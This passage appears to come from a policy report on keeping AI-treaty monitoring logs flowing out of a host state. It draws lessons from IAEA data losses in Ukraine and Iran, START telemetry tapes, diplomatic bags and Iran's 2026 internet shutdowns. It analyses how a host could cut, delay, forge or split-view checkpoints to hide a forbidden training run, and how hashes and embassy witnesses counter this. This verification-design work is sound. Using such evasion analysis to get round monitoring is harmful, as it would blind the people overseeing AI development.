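Ryabkov also argued that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. This argument has some merit, because the stations exist to detect nuclear explosions, and here they might have revealed the design of a missile engine, which the treaty does not ban. The CTBTO's confidentiality rules give only limited protection, since all member states can see the data. A host could make the same complaint about an AI log that exposed a company's research.

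The legal position has not improved since. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026) reports that 179 states had ratified the treaty by September 2026, but that the Russian foreign ministry called its prospects unclear and blamed mainly the United States. An AI agreement that starts monitoring before it enters into force would have the same gap. The parties could close it with a short separate agreement that requires them to send checkpoints from the first day and sets a penalty for unexplained silence.

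### Links that inspectors bring with them

The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, and the CTBTO has designed communications for them that do not depend on the host country's network. Inspectors must reach the country's point of entry within six days of a request. They need contact with Vienna from there and, 36 hours later, from their base near the suspected test.

In *On-Site Inspection Communications System*, Mironiuc describes equipment that the CTBTO can deploy anywhere in the world within those six days. Broadband satellite terminals, possibly from Starlink or OneWeb, carry most of the data, with Iridium satellite phones as a backup. Radios connect the teams across an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The systems overlap so that no single failure cuts the inspectors off. Mironiuc reports that satellite broadband proved highly reliable in recent exercises, though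 inspectors need regular training to keep up with the equipment.

The CTBTO scheduled its third large exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant during the exercise that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). Some played the inspectors and others the inspected state. But Namibia had agreed to host them, so such an exercise is a better test of coping with distance and terrain than of coping with a government that jams signals or holds terminals at customs.

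Inspections under the test-ban treaty can begin only once it is in force, so this equipment could not have helped in 2019. For an AI treaty, the satellite terminal and the backup phone are more useful than the timetable, because six days plus 36 hours is far too slow when a forbidden run could fit into a 72-hour cut. The equipment would have to be at the data centre, tested and licensed, before anyone cuts the line.

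## Nuclear inspectors' data lines and memory cards in Ukraine and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body in Vienna that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, already keeps its own recording equipment in the nuclear plants it inspects. At Chernobyl in 2022, the agency received no data from its equipment for two months, then recovered everything the devices had stored. In Iran, its devices also continued recording, but the government kept the recordings.

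### From the camera to Vienna

The agency's checks, called safeguards, depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happened at a site between visits. For example, inspectors might measure the spent fuel in a cask, seal the lid and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact a year later and the footage shows nobody opening the cask, they don't have to measure the fuel again.

The cameras sign and encrypt each picture inside a tamper-resistant housing and store it on a memory card. Batteries keep them running if the power fails. An electronic seal sends light pulses through a loop of optical fibre that passes through whatever it secures, and records the time whenever the loop is opened or closed. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency has begun to replace its main electronic seal with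 the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. "Asymmetric" refers to public-key cryptography, which Sandia also recommended for test-ban sensors.

Inspectors can collect the data by hand at the site, or computers in Vienna or a regional office can fetch it from the devices, which is called remote data transmission. Remote transmission saves inspectors the trip and shows early when a device is deteriorating. The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, sensors and electronic seals above 99.9 percent, but it calculates this figure from system failures per use, so a working camera whose data line has been cut would presumably count as available.

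The data can travel over an ordinary broadband line. *Implementation experiences on IAEA remote monitoring in India*, by Sankaran Nair, Temesgen and colleagues, describes a facility that has sent seal data to Vienna every day since early 2017. It uses an encrypted tunnel over a connection of about two megabits per second, supplied by an Indian internet provider. The agency's own hardware encrypts the data, and the provider can't read or alter them, but the paper lists interruptions of the provider's service among the practical problems. The agency sends the seal data back to the Indian authorities once a month, after India has declared what happened at the facility, so India has to commit to its account before it sees the agency's evidence.

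The European Space Agency counted more than 140 remotely read IAEA systems worldwide in about 2008. Fifty measured radiation, and the other 90 were surveillance systems with a total of 340 cameras. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes rapid growth, so the number today is probably much higher. Smartt also lists obstacles, including unreliable power and some states' reluctance to allow any transmission.

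States have a reason to allow remote transmission, because it means fewer inspections. In Ukraine, the IAEA's devices normally transmit in real time from every nuclear power plant, and the agency's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) explains that inspectors visit such facilities less often as long as the transmission works. An AI treaty could offer the same arrangement, with few visits while checkpoints arrive on time and an inspection soon after they stop.

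### The right to communicate

The IAEA's right to send data out of a country rests mainly on the Model Additional Protocol, which its board adopted in 1997 as a template for agreements that give inspectors more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. Article 14 requires the state to "permit and protect free communications" between inspectors and the agency's offices. This includes "attended and unattended transmission of information" from the agency's devices, so a camera may send data when no inspector is present. The agency may also use "internationally established systems of direct communications, including satellite systems" that are not in use in the country.

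An AI treaty could adapt this wording for checkpoints, but it would have to be stricter. Article 14 requires the agency to consult the state about satellite links and similar systems, and to take account of the state's need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive design information. Either side can ask to settle the details of transmission in a separate document. The article sets no deadline for agreeing on that document or for repairing a broken line, and no specific penalty for leaving a line broken.

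The right to communicate under Article 14 exists only where a state applies the additional protocol. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, 144 had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It began applying the protocol provisionally in 2016 and stopped in February 2021, which ended the agency's rights under Article 14. In an AI treaty, the right to communicate would be more secure in the main text, because a state could not drop it without leaving the treaty.

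### Two months without data from Chernobyl

Russian troops took control of the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022. Its reactors had long been shut down, but the site still held large amounts of spent fuel. Ukraine, the legal host, wanted the agency's data to reach Vienna, but the occupying army controlled everything around the equipment.

The data stopped on 27 February, according to the IAEA. The agency announced the loss on 8 March in *Update 15* (2022). A day later, in *Update 16* (2022), it said it had also lost the data from Zaporizhzhya, Ukraine's largest nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied on 4 March. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the reason was not immediately clear. The devices were designed to store data on site, but the agency did not know whether they were still working or how much storage space they had.

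Chernobyl lost its external electricity on 9 March and had a stable supply again from 14 March. The data had stopped ten days before the power failed, so the power failure can't have been the original cause. In September, the IAEA (2022) attributed the interruptions at both sites to failures at local mobile and landline providers. This does not establish why the providers' service failed, since an army that occupies a region can switch off its telephone network.

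Russian forces left Chernobyl on 31 March, and IAEA staff arrived on 26 April. Over two days, inspectors verified the nuclear material while technicians upgraded the monitoring equipment and set up new satellite transmission channels. In early May the agency reported in *Update 74* (2022) that it had recovered the data from all its unattended systems at the site, and that all but one facility were transmitting again. The last facility resumed within days, and *Update 75* (2022) announced the full restoration, which Nuclear Engineering International dates to 11 May.

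The agency could account for the 58 days between the cut and its visit by reading what its devices had stored or by measuring the fuel again. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. After an outage, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but not the computations those chips had done, so they would depend much more on the stored log.

A year of entries from a treaty log should fit on the cheapest memory card. The data centre in the 72-hour example adds 150 entries an hour, which comes to 1.3 gigabytes a year at one kilobyte per entry.

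The IAEA installed the satellite link at Chernobyl almost four weeks after the occupiers had left, so the link shows only that satellites can replace damaged local networks when the authorities on the ground cooperate. ESA had included Chernobyl in a satellite pilot project for the IAEA in about 2008, but whatever remained of that earlier link in 2022 did not keep the data flowing.

### Zaporizhzhya under continued occupation

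At Zaporizhzhya, which remained occupied, data transmission resumed in the spring but stopped again on 30 May. Energoatom, the plant's Ukrainian operator, restored the connection on 10 June with help from the telephone company Vodafone, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022). Energoatom said that the plant's servers had preserved all the data and that the IAEA had confirmed receiving them. The IAEA said the interruption lasted almost two weeks.

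By September the IAEA still had no backup satellite link at the plant, which remained occupied. It said only that installing one had not been possible and that it was imperative to keep the existing lines open. Its staff could not reach the plant until that month, which may be why. Whatever the reason, the agency got a second route only at the site the occupiers had left. This is another reason to install a treaty site's satellite terminal before the first outage.

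Even a working data line would not have covered everything at Zaporizhzhya. The plant keeps spent fuel in heavily shielded casks whose seals cannot transmit, so the agency did not know what the seals had recorded until inspectors arrived in September. Inspectors also have to see a reactor's core after refuelling, before the operator closes the reactor. Two reactors stood open for this reason, and their annual inspections had been overdue since mid-July.

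Nuclear Engineering International reported that two facilities at Chernobyl stopped transmitting again later in 2022, and that Grossi suspected a fault in the agency's own equipment. A host government could cite earlier faults like this to disguise a deliberate cut.

### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran accepted additional monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers. Among other places, the IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Counting the parts there makes it harder to equip a secret enrichment plant. The deal allowed the IAEA to collect measurements automatically, but only as far as an IAEA workspace at each nuclear site, so someone still had to take the data out of the country.

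The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the additional monitoring if the sanctions stayed in place. On 21 February 2021, two days before the law was to take effect, Grossi reached a temporary understanding in Tehran. The agency's equipment would go on recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organization said it would hand them over if the sanctions ended and otherwise erase them.

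In May the two sides extended the understanding by a month, and it lapsed on 24 June. Most of the cameras stayed in place, but they needed servicing and new memory cards about every three months. On 12 September Grossi and Iran's new nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that IAEA inspectors could service the equipment and replace the cards. The used cards would remain in Iran under both sides' seals, so neither side could open them without the other noticing.

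The inspectors therefore handled the agency's own recordings every few months but had to leave them in Iran. An inspector carrying a memory card is an out-of-band channel, like a diplomatic courier, and needs no network, so it would work even during an internet shutdown like the one Iran imposed in 2026. It failed in 2021 because Iran had not agreed to let the cards leave, and a better data line would have failed for the same reason.

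### The missing storage unit at Karaj

On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran called the attack sabotage and blamed Israel. It removed the agency's four cameras from the workshop and showed them to inspectors in early September. One camera was destroyed and another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's storage unit was missing.

Iran also refused to let inspectors install new cameras there. Iranian officials suspected that the attackers had used the old ones, which the IAEA denied. In December the two sides agreed that the agency would reinstall cameras at Karaj and give Iranian security officials a sample camera to examine, with inspectors present. This was a real case of the problem Simmons had studied, and letting the host examine a sample resembles the Cold War proposal for treaty sensors. But the two sides took almost six months to agree,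 and the workshop had no cameras in the meantime.

Nobody outside Iran could establish whether the explosion had destroyed the missing unit or someone had removed it. Grossi said publicly that he had doubts about its disappearance.

### From the removal of the cameras to November 2026

In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by having 27 cameras taken down, along with other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. About 40 cameras that the agency used for its ordinary safeguards remained. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency could no longer maintain continuity of knowledge about the activities the removed cameras had covered.

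The IAEA reinstalled some cameras at workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, but Iran did not give it access to those recordings either. The agency later concluded that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and certain centrifuge parts.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, according to an IAEA (2026) report to the agency's board. Iran then passed another law restricting cooperation with the agency. On 9 September Grossi signed a new agreement with the Iranian foreign minister. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. They did not get back into the bombed facilities.

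The IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped all its verification work inside Iran in February 2026. A new war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for nearly a year, according to an IAEA (2026) board document.

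The position had not improved by November 2026. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but not let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed...*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

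### What the agency lost

The losses in Iran had different causes, which matters to anyone designing a log. The agency's cameras made recordings for most of the period from February 2021 to June 2022. If Iran had handed over the memory cards in the summer of 2022, the agency could have reconstructed much of what the workshops had made. For other periods, no recordings existed.

| Place and period | State of the recordings | Could the agency still have recovered them? |
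|---|---|---|
| Most monitored sites, February 2021 to June 2022 | On cards in Iran | Yes, if Iran handed over intact cards |
| Karaj, the destroyed camera, before 23 June 2021 | Storage unit missing | Only if someone found the unit |
| Karaj, from 23 June 2021 until the new cameras | Never made | No |
| Places where Iran had the cameras removed, from June 2022 | Never made | No |

At Chernobyl the agency could measure the spent fuel again because it was still there. Counting centrifuges is less useful, because inspectors can count only the machines that Iran shows them. If a workshop made parts for 1,000 centrifuges during a gap in monitoring and Iran declares 800, inspecting those 800 won't reveal the other 200. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with chips. If the verifier loses track of deliveries for a year, it can count the chips in the declared data centres afterwards, but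 it can't tell how many went elsewhere.

A host can exploit this by withholding old recordings to gain leverage in negotiations, as Iran did over sanctions. Meanwhile, the unprotected interval keeps growing. By 8 June 2022 it had lasted 470 days for the equipment covered by the understanding, although the cameras had worked for most of that time.

### If a hash had left every day

The 340 cameras in ESA's count took 150,000 pictures a day and, together with the radiation detectors, produced up to two gigabytes of data. If each camera had computed a hash of its recording at the end of every day, and Iran had let the hashes go to Vienna, the cameras would have sent only 11 kilobytes a day.

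For the 27 cameras that Iran had removed, a Merkle tree could have combined each day's hashes into a single root. All 470 roots would have fit into 15 kilobytes, or about ten printed pages. An Iranian official could have read out each day's 64 hexadecimal digits over the telephone. To check one camera's recording against a root, the agency would have needed at most five other hashes, since a tree with five levels can hold 32 cameras.

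The pictures were already signed, so Iran could not simply have replaced them. But a state that holds a camera for years may be able to extract the signing key and then sign a false recording with any date. A hash that reached Vienna in 2021 would expose this forgery even if the signature were valid. It would also reveal whether someone had deleted a few hours from a card.

| What the host does | With signed recordings only | With a daily hash abroad as well |
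|---|---|---|
| Forges a recording without the key | The signature check fails | The hash does not match either |
| Forges a recording with a stolen key | The forgery may pass | The hash does not match |
| Switches a camera off | The agency finds out when it next sees the camera or the card | The next day's hash does not arrive |
| Destroys a card | The card is missing | The card is still missing |
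| Refuses to hand over a card | The agency cannot see the recording | The agency still cannot see it |

The third row may have been the most useful in practice. After February 2021 the agency could not tell from Vienna whether a camera was still running. If a hash had been missing, the agency would have asked about it the next day, although Iran could have blamed the telephone line.

A hash would have helped little with the missing unit at Karaj. It would have proved that the camera made a recording on 22 June, the day before the attack, but it could not have shown whether the unit burned in the workshop or was kept by an official. Nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, so a hash also could not recover recordings that Iran erased, as it threatened to do, or those on a card stored in a building that was later bombed.

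Iran might have refused to export even the hashes, because a foreign device can hide a message in them. After Karaj, Iran was unlikely to accept the agency's word that its cameras did not do this. The agency could have hashed the encrypted recording and given Iran a copy of the encrypted file, so that Iran could check every hash without seeing the pictures. The two sides would also have had to agree on how the camera chose its random values, so that it could not hide bits in them.

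Letting the hashes out would otherwise have had few disadvantages for Iran. It could still have withheld the recordings until the sanctions ended, as it wanted to. The recordings might have become more valuable in the negotiations, because the agency would have had better reason to trust them once it got them. A state that plans to tamper with its recordings has a motive to refuse to let hashes out, but it would have trouble explaining the refusal once it has a way to check that the hashes carry no other information.

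### Missile-test tapes under START

The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, handled recordings differently. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The other side can work out much about the missile's capabilities from these measurements, which include data on its acceleration and the separation of its stages. START required each party to broadcast all telemetry from tests of its long-range ballistic missiles and, with limited exceptions, not to encrypt it. After each test, the party also had to give the other side tapes of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them.

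The treaty required each party to hand over the tapes on time, so a party that failed to do so had broken it, even if nobody could prove that it was hiding a forbidden missile. Under the Iranian understanding of 2021, by contrast, delivery of the cards depended on the end of the sanctions, so keeping them did not violate the understanding.

The broadcasts also made it risky to alter a tape. Each side could intercept part of the other's telemetry with its own ships, aircraft and ground stations, and compare it with the tape. A party altering a tape did not know exactly which parts the other side had received. An exported hash would provide a similar check on a treaty log, but it would cover every entry.

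Both parties to START tested missiles and handed over tapes, so a government that withheld its own could expect to stop receiving the other's. Iran had no such incentive, because only its recordings were at stake. An AI treaty between the United States and China could be reciprocal in the same way as START, since both have large data centres to monitor. Reciprocity did not guarantee that the missile-data exchange would stay at the same level, however. START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, limited the exchange to five launches a year for each side.

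## Embassy links and the diplomatic bag

In Iran, IAEA inspectors could handle their own memory cards but had no right to take them out of the country. A foreign embassy, by contrast, may send its official papers home in a sealed diplomatic bag that the host state may not open or hold back. A witness working inside an embassy would therefore have a protected route out of the country, but the checkpoints would first have to get from the data centre to the embassy, across territory the host controls.

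### What Article 27 protects

The embassy's rights come from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The United Nations' status page for the treaty, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, lists 193 parties. Britain's *Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964* reproduces Article 27, which requires the host to "permit and protect free communication" for all official purposes. An embassy may use any appropriate means, including couriers and messages in code, to reach its own government and that government's other embassies and consulates. The one exception is a wireless transmitter, which an embassy may install and use only with the host's consent.

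The diplomatic bag can be any package or set of packages visibly marked as a diplomatic bag. It may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. Its courier carries a document stating his status and the number of packages, and the host country may not arrest him. An embassy can also appoint a courier for a single trip. Chile proposed this rule, thinking of an embassy that unrest had cut off from its government.

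The ban on opening or detaining the bag is stricter than the earlier custom, as the legal scholar Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. Under that custom, a host that suspected misuse could challenge the courier, and the embassy's government then either took the bag back unopened or let both sides inspect it. The United Nations records of the 1961 conference show that the United States and the United Arab Republic wanted to keep a similar option, but the conference kept the absolute rule. Spain's delegate had objected that a host might reject the bag several times and so cut an embassy off, and the Soviet delegate had warned that a host could block the channel "for genuine or invented motives".

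A diplomatic bag is slow but could easily hold a year of checkpoints. An embassy can also send a checkpoint home as an ordinary message, but that message crosses the host's network. Article 27 forbids the host to interfere with the message, but the host could block it and blame a broken cable.

### The transmitter clause

Denza calls the embassy transmitter "probably the most controversial issue" of the 1961 conference. Most rules of diplomacy affect all states alike, because every state both sends and receives diplomats. At the time, however, only technologically advanced states operated embassy transmitters, so other states would have faced the risks without the benefits.

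India's delegate, who introduced the proposal to require consent, gave mainly technical reasons. If forty or fifty embassies in one capital broadcast on whatever channels they liked, they would disrupt other radio services, and a powerful transmitter might accidentally set off nearby explosives. Other delegates had political fears. The Nigerian delegate thought that an embassy opposed to the ruling party might interfere in the affairs of a young state. Iran's delegate mentioned propaganda and threats to national security, and Tunisia's said that small countries might have to defend themselves against the missions of powerful ones.

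Britain answered that wireless was a normal means of communication and that a host could respond to abuse by expelling the ambassador or breaking off relations. Israel's delegate pointed out that commercial services might be unavailable during strikes or emergencies. France doubted that a host could enforce a consent rule, since it would have to open the bag to keep a transmitter out and enter the embassy to check how one was used. India replied that even less developed countries had instruments to detect transmitters.

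Britain proposed that embassies should only have to notify the host of a transmitter. Instead, 41 states voted in committee to require the host's consent, against the wishes of all the major powers, according to Denza. The committee's version also required "proper arrangements" for using the transmitter under the host's laws, which might have implied a right to inspect it. On 11 April 1961 the full conference deleted those words by 57 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions.

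Before the vote, Iran's delegate asked whether a host could withdraw its consent. Tunisia's delegate, one of the sponsors, said it could do so at any time if an embassy misused the transmitter. The Soviet delegate later cautioned that the conference's silence about such interpretations did not mean it agreed with them.

A permit is little use if the host can revoke it to cut off the log. Licences for satellite terminals have the same problem. The parties to an AI treaty could instead consent to embassy transmitters in the treaty itself, for as long as it lasts. To address the old fears, they could limit each transmitter to messages of a fixed size and format. The clause requiring consent does not mention receivers, so an embassy should not need permission to pick up checkpoints that the host broadcasts by radio.

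### Consulates and UN bodies

A large data centre may be hundreds of kilometres from the capital, and the nearest foreign mission may be a consulate rather than an embassy. Consulates have similar rights to embassies, but their bags often have weaker protection. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a host state with serious reason to suspect a consular bag may ask the sending state to open it, and may send it back if that state refuses.

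*Information received from Governments* (1982), a collection by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts international law, reproduces several of Austria's consular treaties. Those from the 1970s with Romania, Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Hungary all require consent for a transmitter, and the Romanian and Bulgarian ones also provide for returning a suspect bag. A consulate that collects checkpoints would do better to give them to a courier from its embassy, because Article 27 covers traffic between the consulate and the embassy.

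Austria also told the Commission that it considered X-raying diplomatic bags compatible with Article 27, though legal scholars are divided on this. X-rays would not damage a printed checkpoint or reveal anything secret. But Austria added that airlines might refuse to carry people who declined the screening, and a missed flight would delay a checkpoint just as a seizure would.

International organizations have comparable rights where they have their headquarters. Austria's agreement with the IAEA exempts the agency's official messages from censorship and interception, and gives its couriers and sealed bags the same privileges as diplomatic ones. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organization, has the same terms. These agreements bind Austria, where the messages arrive, but not the state under inspection, which has to grant such rights separately, as states do when they accept Article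 14 of the Model Additional Protocol. An AI treaty body would need these rights from both its host country and the states it inspects.

### Opened bags and detained staff

According to Denza, states that interfered with diplomatic communications traditionally did so covertly and denied it if anyone found out. Some recent cases have been much more open.

In November 2013 Spain's Guardia Civil opened and searched a British diplomatic bag at the border with Gibraltar. The British Foreign Office called this a "serious infringement" of the Vienna Convention, according to Your Gibraltar TV's *Foreign Office Describes Frontier Bag Incident As A "Serious Infringement"*. Spain and Britain were NATO allies, so friendly relations do not guarantee that a bag will cross a border unopened.

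On 28 January 2026 a Dutch diplomat at Tehran airport refused to let officials scan his bags, citing his immunity. The officials seized the bags and took them to a side room, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands and Iran in row after officials open diplomatic bag* (2026). The two governments discussed the matter privately until 23 February, when Iranian state television showed border guards opening a package that appeared to contain a Starlink satellite modem and several satellite phones. Iran bans such equipment. The Dutch government called Iran's account factually incorrect but would not say what was in the package.

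The Netherlands summoned Iran's ambassador the next day. The Dutch foreign ministry said it had repeatedly asked for the goods back (Reuters, *Netherlands summons Iranian ambassador over seizure of diplomatic luggage*, 2026). Iran summoned the Dutch ambassador in turn (The Caspian Post, *Iran Summons Dutch Ambassador Over Starlink Luggage of Embassy Staff*).

Some reports describe the seized items as luggage and others as a diplomatic shipment, and the difference matters legally. A host country may inspect a diplomat's personal baggage if it has serious grounds to suspect that it contains prohibited articles, but it may never open the diplomatic bag. A checkpoint should therefore travel in a marked and sealed package, with courier's papers, rather than in a suitcase.

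The Dutch government knew about the seizure at once, but the public learned of it only 26 days later, from Iran. A government that discovers a blocked checkpoint may also keep quiet while it negotiates. If other parties to an AI treaty rely on that checkpoint, the treaty should require the embassy to report the loss to them within, say, a day.

Embassy staff are also at risk. In July 2026 France accused Iran of detaining two French embassy employees for several hours, interrogating them and assaulting at least one. Iran lodged its own protest about the same two people, according to bne IntelliNews' *France summons Iranian envoy over detention, assault of two Paris embassy staff* (2026).

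These governments mostly protested, but a protest does not recover a package. A checkpoint is easier to replace than a satellite modem because the embassy can keep a copy. If officials seize one bag, the embassy can send the same 208 bytes in the next bag or in a coded telegram, so the host has to stop every copy to keep the checkpoint from getting out.

Open violations also remain unusual. Higgins (1985), in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities*, attributed generally good compliance to reciprocity, since almost every host has an embassy in the sending state and wants the same protection for it. If the United States and China each placed a witness in the other's capital, a government that interfered with the other's witness would put its own at risk.

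### From the data centre to the embassy

The witness in the embassy could be a small computer. Once a checkpoint reaches it, the entries the checkpoint covers are protected, even if the embassy can't reach its own government for another week. The embassy has to be secure. Under the Convention, the host's police may not enter the building without the head of mission's consent.

An inspector or an attaché, a specialist on the embassy's staff, could fetch the checkpoint and take it to the embassy. A printout is better than a memory stick, because both sides can read everything on it and it can't infect the embassy's computers. A single QR code holds up to 2,953 bytes, enough for a stripped checkpoint with an ML-DSA-44 signature, and a second code can hold the consistency proof. The visitor would bring the size of the last checkpoint the embassy has, so the site can print the right proof. The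 visitor could also bring a random number for the sealed device to sign, to prove that the checkpoint is new.

The host can stop the attaché from bringing the printout back to the embassy by turning the attaché away, seizing the printout or closing the road. Article 26 of the Convention allows a host to restrict diplomats' travel in zones it closes for national security, and a host may expel a diplomat without giving a reason. Seizing the printout is unlawful, however, if it counts as an embassy document, because the Convention protects those even outside the building. An AI treaty should state that the printout counts as one. The embassy will notice any of this interference the same day. Even without interference, the unprotected interval can last seven days if the attaché comes only once a week.

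Alternatively, the treaty could require the host to publish every checkpoint where all embassies can read it, for example on a domestic website, by radio or on a screen at the foreign ministry. No foreigner would then have to enter the site. Copying a published checkpoint is also ordinary diplomatic work, since Article 3 lists "ascertaining by all lawful means conditions and developments" in the host country among an embassy's functions.

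The host can defeat publication only by stopping it, delaying it or showing different versions to different embassies. If publication stops, every embassy in the capital notices within the hour, and the host would have trouble blaming a technical fault because it can send a printout to the capital by car. A steady delay is harder to notice, so the device should sign a fresh random number from the embassies every day. The host could show each visitor to a website a different version, but could not easily do this with a radio broadcast.

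Several embassies could also collect checkpoints separately and compare them. If seven embassies each sent someone once a week, on different days, the longest normal gap would fall from seven days to one, and a host that wanted 72 undisturbed hours would have to stop two consecutive visits by different countries. If five embassies visited only on weekdays, the host would have 72 hours between Friday noon and Monday noon without stopping anyone.

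The embassies can compare their checkpoints in person in the capital, so the host can't keep a split view hidden by cutting the network. The host could still close the whole area around the data centre, which would block all seven visitors because they have to use the same roads, but all seven governments would then have grounds to complain.

| Route to the embassy | Longest normal gap | What the host must do to gain 72 hours | Who notices |
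|---|---|---|---|
| One embassy visits weekly | 7 days | Nothing, if the run fits between visits | Nobody |
| The host publishes hourly | 1 hour | Stop publication for three days | Every embassy, within an hour |
| Seven embassies visit on different days | 1 day | Stop two visits in a row | The embassies it turns away, and the others when they compare |

Publication is the best everyday route because it is fast and makes a gap obvious to many governments at once. A few visits would still be useful to check that the published checkpoints come from the sealed device on the site.

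### Spies, closed embassies and rivals without relations

Host governments suspect embassies of spying, with some reason. An attaché who visits a sensitive data centre every week could watch deliveries or try to recruit staff. The host can limit this risk by handing over the printout at the gate or in the nearest town, and publication removes the need for most visits. Neither measure would satisfy a host that objects to the checkpoint itself, but that host could no longer cite spying as its reason.

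A more serious problem is that embassies may close in a crisis, when a government may be most tempted to break an agreement. *The war in Iran has left hundreds of U.S. diplomats in limbo* (Kelemen, 2026) reports that the United States reduced staff at its missions in the Gulf in 2026 because Iran was attacking the states that hosted them, and that in July hundreds of diplomats did not know whether they would return. A war can therefore reduce embassy staff even in countries that did not start it.

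Closing the embassy does not undo what it has already witnessed, and departing staff need to take only the newest checkpoint. But the embassy should not wait until then to send checkpoints home, because its staff may be unable to leave. Revolutionaries who took over the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 held its staff for more than a year with the new government's acquiescence.

Some rivals have no embassies in each other's capitals. The United States broke off relations with Iran in 1980 and has had no embassy in Tehran since. In such cases the Convention allows a third country to look after a state's interests, provided the host accepts that country. The third country could also collect checkpoints, but the host would have a say in who collects them.

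A third country's embassy could also act as a witness in its own name. It could not alter a checkpoint, but under pressure from the host it could withhold one or cosign two conflicting versions. A small country that depends on the host for trade might give in.

The remedy is to use several such embassies. With seven witnesses, one of them dishonest, Möller's rule requires at least five cosignatures to rule out a split view. The log can then lose one of the six honest embassies and keep running even if the dishonest one refuses to sign. If the host government gets two honest embassies to stop, by pressure or by expelling their staff, the dishonest one can halt the log by refusing to sign.

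## Satellite terminals in Iran during the 2026 shutdowns

A satellite terminal at a data centre could send checkpoints out of the country without a courier or the host's cables. In 2026, Iran's government twice cut the country off from the internet and tried to stop people from using Starlink, the broadband service that the American company SpaceX provides through low-orbit satellites. Some terminals kept working, but their owners had hidden them, whereas the host would know exactly where a treaty terminal is.

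### Two nationwide shutdowns

The government shut down the internet from 8 to 25 January 2026, during mass protests, and again when a war with the United States and Israel began at the end of February. The wartime shutdown lasted until 26 May. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) dates the start of that shutdown to 28 February, while *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates it to 1 March and counts 86 days. After 86 days, a log with hourly checkpoints would have had 2,064 waiting to be sent, compared with 72 in the earlier example.

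The Iranian state controls the gateways and operators that carry the country's international traffic. As Digital Impact Lab points out, the government can therefore impose a shutdown just by giving an order to a small number of companies.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka examined the shutdowns using daily scans for responding machines, test connections from five vantage points, and the announcements that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. In 2019 Iran withdrew some of these announcements. In 2022 and 2026 it left 80 to 88 percent of its address ranges announced but discarded the traffic, so anyone who watched only the announcements would have thought most of the country was still connected.

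The scans were misleading too. After each shutdown they seemed to find about 3.6 times as many machines in Iran as before. The test connections showed that most of these roughly three million machines did not exist, and that a device at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies.

A witness that misses a checkpoint can test whether the data centre is still online by sending a random number for the sealed device to sign. This is a better test than checking route announcements or unsigned replies, because the host can leave the announcements in place and fake the replies.

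Some Iranian addresses stayed reachable because their traffic went through foreign carriers and bypassed the point where Iran discarded packets. A data centre with its own line to a foreign carrier might also escape a national shutdown, but the host could still cut that line at the site's fence.

Iranians also complained online that institutions close to the Revolutionary Guards kept their access. Digital Impact Lab suspected that two of these posts were coordinated, but it notes that Iranians commonly call phone lines that the state exempts from filtering "white SIM cards". A government that can exempt these lines can also exempt one for checkpoints. If a treaty required this, the host could not blame missing checkpoints on a national shutdown.

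### How interference degrades a terminal

A satellite's signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground. A nearby transmitter can jam it by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies, which makes the terminal misread some of the data and lose packets. A jammer on the ground usually covers a limited area, because hills and buildings block its signal and a dish that points at the sky picks up little from the side.

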